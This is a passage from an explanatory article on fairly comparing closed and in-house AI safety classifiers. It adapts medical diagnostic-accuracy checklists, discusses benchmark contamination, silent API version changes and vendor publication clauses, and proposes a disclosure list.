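QUADAS-C is a checklist for studies that compare the accuracy of two or more diagnostic tests. Its developers surveyed 24 experts in four rounds, then revised a first version after potential users tried it, according to *QUADAS-C* (2021). It extends QUADAS-2, a successor to the checklist that Kane applied to the police studies. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in each test's own results, then answer further questions about the comparison. The main questions, adapted to safety detectors, are as follows.

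| Domain | Question about two medical tests | Question about two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did every patient have both tests, or did chance decide who had which? | Did both classifiers receive the same prompts? |
| Index test | Did the people reading each test not know the other's result? | Did the evaluator choose prompts or thresholds after seeing either classifier's verdicts on the test set? |
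| Index test | Did the study avoid giving one test an advantage? | Did the evaluator tune only one classifier, or train it on data from the benchmark's source? |
| Reference standard | Did the reference standard leave out the results of both tests? | Did either classifier, or a related model, help select or label the prompts? |
| Flow and timing | Were the two tests close together in time, with similar amounts of missing data? | Did both classifiers run in the same period, and did the evaluator treat errors and time-outs alike? |

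Patient selection can be difficult in medicine because giving every patient both tests may be expensive or painful. Classifiers can easily read the same prompts, so most benchmark comparisons pass the question of whether every case received both tests. But QUADAS-2 also has a question about two-gate designs, which draw positive and negative cases from separate sources. A benchmark that takes its harmful prompts from AdvBench and its benign ones from Dolly would fail that question.

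Excluding missing results can substantially change a classifier's measured sensitivity. Suppose that 20 of the closed classifier's 60 misses in the running example were prompts that the service rejected as too long. If the evaluator drops them for the closed classifier only, its sensitivity rises from 440/500 (88%) to 440/480 (92%). A customer whose product would let those prompts through should count them as misses.

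QUADAS-C doesn't cover comparisons that take each test's accuracy from a different study, according to the University of Bristol's guidance. Goehausen and Sousa's comparison of Gate with Lakera Guard is one of these, because they took Lakera's figures from third parties.

### Which question would catch overlap?

The most relevant question is the one about test review bias in the index test domain of QUADAS-2. But a reviewer who takes it literally could answer that the software received only the prompts during the test, and miss the overlap between its training data and the test set. The QUADAS-C question about giving one test an advantage is broad enough to catch this overlap, if the reviewer counts training data as an advantage.

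Questions in the other domains would probably not reveal that a vendor had trained on the test set. An evaluator could satisfy them by drawing prompts at random from a benchmark, having experts label them blind and running both classifiers on the same afternoon, even if the vendor had trained on every prompt.

Reviewers of medical AI have already had to decide where problems with training data belong in a risk-of-bias checklist. In *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning*, Nieri, Serni and colleagues (2025) applied the QUADAS-C checklist to eight studies of neural networks that look for cancer in photographs of the mouth. The reviewers objected that three studies had used cross-validation on images already in the training and validation data. They rated all three at high risk of bias overall, but gave two of them the high rating in the index test domain and the third in flow and timing.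 In ordinary cross-validation, each version of a network is tested on images it did not train on, so the networks may have had an advantage because the training and test images came from the same source, not because they overlapped.

Their concern affected the review's conclusions. In one of the three studies, a network had a sensitivity of 99%, compared with 90% for surgeons. Nieri and colleagues excluded that study from their comparison of networks with human experts because its researchers had not tested the network on outside images. In the three studies they did combine, the networks' sensitivity was only 2.4 points higher than the experts', with a 95% interval from −9 to 21.

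For a closed classifier, a reviewer can usually answer the question about prior knowledge only with "unclear". Asking explicitly whether either classifier could have trained on the test items, and what the evidence is, would make that answer harder to overlook. The *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024) is a protocol for developing QUADAS-AI, an AI version of the checklist.

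*QUADAS-3* (2026), the new version of the main checklist, replaces the flow and timing domain with one on analysis, and reviewers now rate individual estimates instead of whole studies. This suits guardrail papers because a result on new prompts may be sound even if another in the same paper, on an old benchmark, is not. Reviewers begin by describing an ideal trial. For two safety classifiers, that might be a test of fixed versions on a random sample of next month's traffic, labeled by people who can't see either system's verdicts. QUADAS-C needs some adaptation before reviewers can use it with QUADAS-3.

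### What does STARD-AI add?

STARD is a reporting guideline, so it lists what authors should include but doesn't rate their study. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, adapted it for AI after consulting more than 240 people, adding or changing 18 items. Authors should now report how the developers trained and tested the system, who annotated the data, how an external test set differs from the training data, any commercial interests, and whether the system's outputs are available for audit.

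Those items would reveal overlap, but an evaluator can answer them only for an in-house detector, because a closed classifier's training data is not available. *AUDIT-AI*, the protocol for a study of commercial detectors of AI-written text in scientific papers, shows what researchers can do instead. Under the item on development, it states that the vendors do not disclose this information. The researchers plan to record the detectors' versions, score all the papers within 14 days and keep logs with an identifier for each response. They also declare no financial ties to the vendors.

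Authors can also leave checklist items blank. In one STARD-AI checklist filled out for a sound-based diagnostic test, the entries for sample size, error analysis, commercial interests and stored outputs are empty. A reader can't tell whether the authors thought some of these didn't apply.

Neither QUADAS-C nor STARD-AI was written for safety classifiers. For example, STARD-AI has an item on adverse events from performing the test, but none on whether one jailbreak template accounts for dozens of test prompts.

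### Two public comparisons in 2026

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a software library for running different guardrails, includes a registry of benchmark scores with strict rules for comparing them. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if five things match:

- the revision of the dataset
- the label mapping, which determines what counts as a positive
- the metric
- the threshold policy
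- the harness, meaning the software that ran the test.

The registry keeps separate the results on two releases of ToxicChat, and never ranks an F1 score at the best possible threshold against one at a threshold of 0.5. It shows a missing score as a dash instead of a zero, and gives a source for every number.

Each record can also include a contamination flag. The documentation's example is a prompt-injection detector from the company deepset, with an F1 of 0.91 on deepset's own dataset and a note that the company trained on it. The flag is useful but separate from the five conditions, so a flagged score and a clean one can still count as comparable. A flag for known overlap can't help much when the training data is secret, so an evaluator needs a third value, "unknown", that readers won't mistake for "no overlap". The example record also omits the classifier's version and the test date,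 which matter for a service that changes over time.

Artificial Analysis discloses that it ran its guardrail comparison in partnership with Nvidia, whose models were among those tested, and states that it conducted the analysis independently. It gave every model the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and published its full instructions. It kept dataset names and correct labels out of those instructions so they couldn't give away the answers.

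The article doesn't discuss whether the models were trained on the test examples and their labels. All three datasets are public. WildGuardTest is the test portion of WildGuardMix, and WildGuard was trained on the training portion, which gives it an advantage on that dataset.

The headline figure is the equally weighted average of F1 across the three datasets. XSTest contributes a third of it with only 450 prompts. If training on XSTest raised a model's F1 there by 9 points, its average would rise by 3. The article also provides separate results for each dataset, which are therefore more informative than the average. OpenAI's omni-moderation was the only system that Artificial Analysis couldn't run on its own machines, and the method description doesn't name the version tested.

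### Versions that change without notice

Google's Perspective API is the best-documented case of a closed classifier that changed without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 with the original version of Perspective to 11,676 with the newer one. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

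This also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to score the toxicity of text from 37 models, adding models over time. When the researchers rescored all the text in April 2023, after HELM had been running for about six months, 13 models had different results on the main toxicity measure and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its text had not changed. Perspective's developers had warned that they couldn't announce every update.

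Perspective was the judge in that case, not a competitor, but an evaluator who tests a closed classifier in January and an in-house detector in June has the same problem. Many services don't provide enough information for evaluators to tell whether the model has changed. Of the five that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2024, only two gave a date for the underlying model. All five had an interface version, but a vendor can replace the model without changing the interface.

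The rescoring study recommends keeping a control set and scoring it again whenever a benchmark adds a model. For a closed classifier, an evaluator could send 300 public prompts twice at the start of the test, to check whether the service answers consistently, then send them again at the end and before publication. If the prompts were chosen at random and no label changes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar prompts would get a different label. In the running example, 1% of the 500 harmful prompts is five, far fewer than the closed classifier's lead of 40.

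A vendor can also withdraw a service. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson for researchers who rely on such services for measurement. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun Perspective on an old benchmark or test it on new prompts, so saved verdicts for each prompt will be the only way to check published results.

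### Contracts and the vendor's reply

Some contracts forbid customers to test a service adversarially, use it to develop a competing product, or publish benchmark results. Database companies have used publication bans, known as DeWitt clauses, since the 1980s. The name comes from David DeWitt, a computer scientist in whose benchmark Oracle's database had performed poorly. Other licences allow publication on conditions, such as releasing enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

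These terms can bias the published record as well as reduce it. Suppose ten vendors sell classifiers exactly as good as an in-house detector, and each can veto publication. By chance, about five will come out ahead. If only those five allow publication, every published comparison will favour the vendor. An evaluator should therefore name any service they left out because of its terms, if the contract allows.

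Letting the vendor reply before publication can catch mistakes. Lakera, for example, would quickly notice that an evaluator had left its service in "detect" mode, in which the top-level flag is always false. The evaluator should send the settings, dates and results, set a deadline of perhaps two weeks, and publish the reply. If the vendor changes the service in response, the evaluator should report the original result alongside the new one.

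The evaluator can also use this exchange to ask about overlap. It should name each benchmark and ask whether the vendor searched its training data for the items, how it searched and how many it found. A vendor asked only "Did you train on test data?" may sincerely answer no and be wrong, as the Baszta developers' experience with PL-Guard shows. For private prompts, the evaluator could send hashes (short codes computed from the text) of every ten-word sequence, and the vendor could compare them with hashes of its training data. This would reveal exact copies without the evaluator handing over the prompts.

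### A short disclosure list

A published comparison should include the following:

1. **Systems.** The version and settings of each classifier, the test dates, and any changes in the control set.
2. **Prompts.** Their source, revision and publication date, and how many the evaluator dropped and why.
3. **Labels.** Who assigned them, under what policy, and whether any classifier or language model helped.
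4. **Training data.** For the in-house detector, the results of a search for test items and whether it trained on other data from the same source. For the closed classifier, the vendor's exact answer, or "unknown".
5. **Thresholds.** How the evaluator matched the operating points, and on which prompts.
6. **Results.** Paired counts for harmful and benign prompts, with confidence intervals and a breakdown by type of prompt. Individual verdicts too, if the contract permits.
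7. **Possible overlap.** The breakdown point for any lead by the closed classifier, and the smallest overlap that any audit could reliably have detected.
8. **Interests.** Who built each system, who paid for the test, what the contract restricted, and the vendor's reply.

The paired counts are especially valuable because readers can use them to recalculate McNemar's test and the breakdown point, which they can't do from two F1 scores.

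In the running example, an evaluator might be tempted to write: "The closed classifier is significantly better than our detector at catching harmful prompts (88% versus 80%)." But statistical significance rules out only chance. A defensible version would be:

"In November 2026, the closed classifier caught 440 of 500 harmful benchmark prompts and our detector caught 400, a lead of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 12). Each flagged 25 of 500 benign prompts. We do not know whether the vendor trained on the benchmark. If its classifier catches every prompt it trained on, training on a random 40% of the harmful prompts could explain the whole lead."

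The vendor's reply could make the second half more favourable. If a search of its training data found only 12 of the harmful prompts, memorising them could account for at most 12 of the 40 extra catches, regardless of how the vendor chose them. The evaluator could then report that limit instead of the 40% and describe how the vendor searched, because near-copies the search missed could still have helped.
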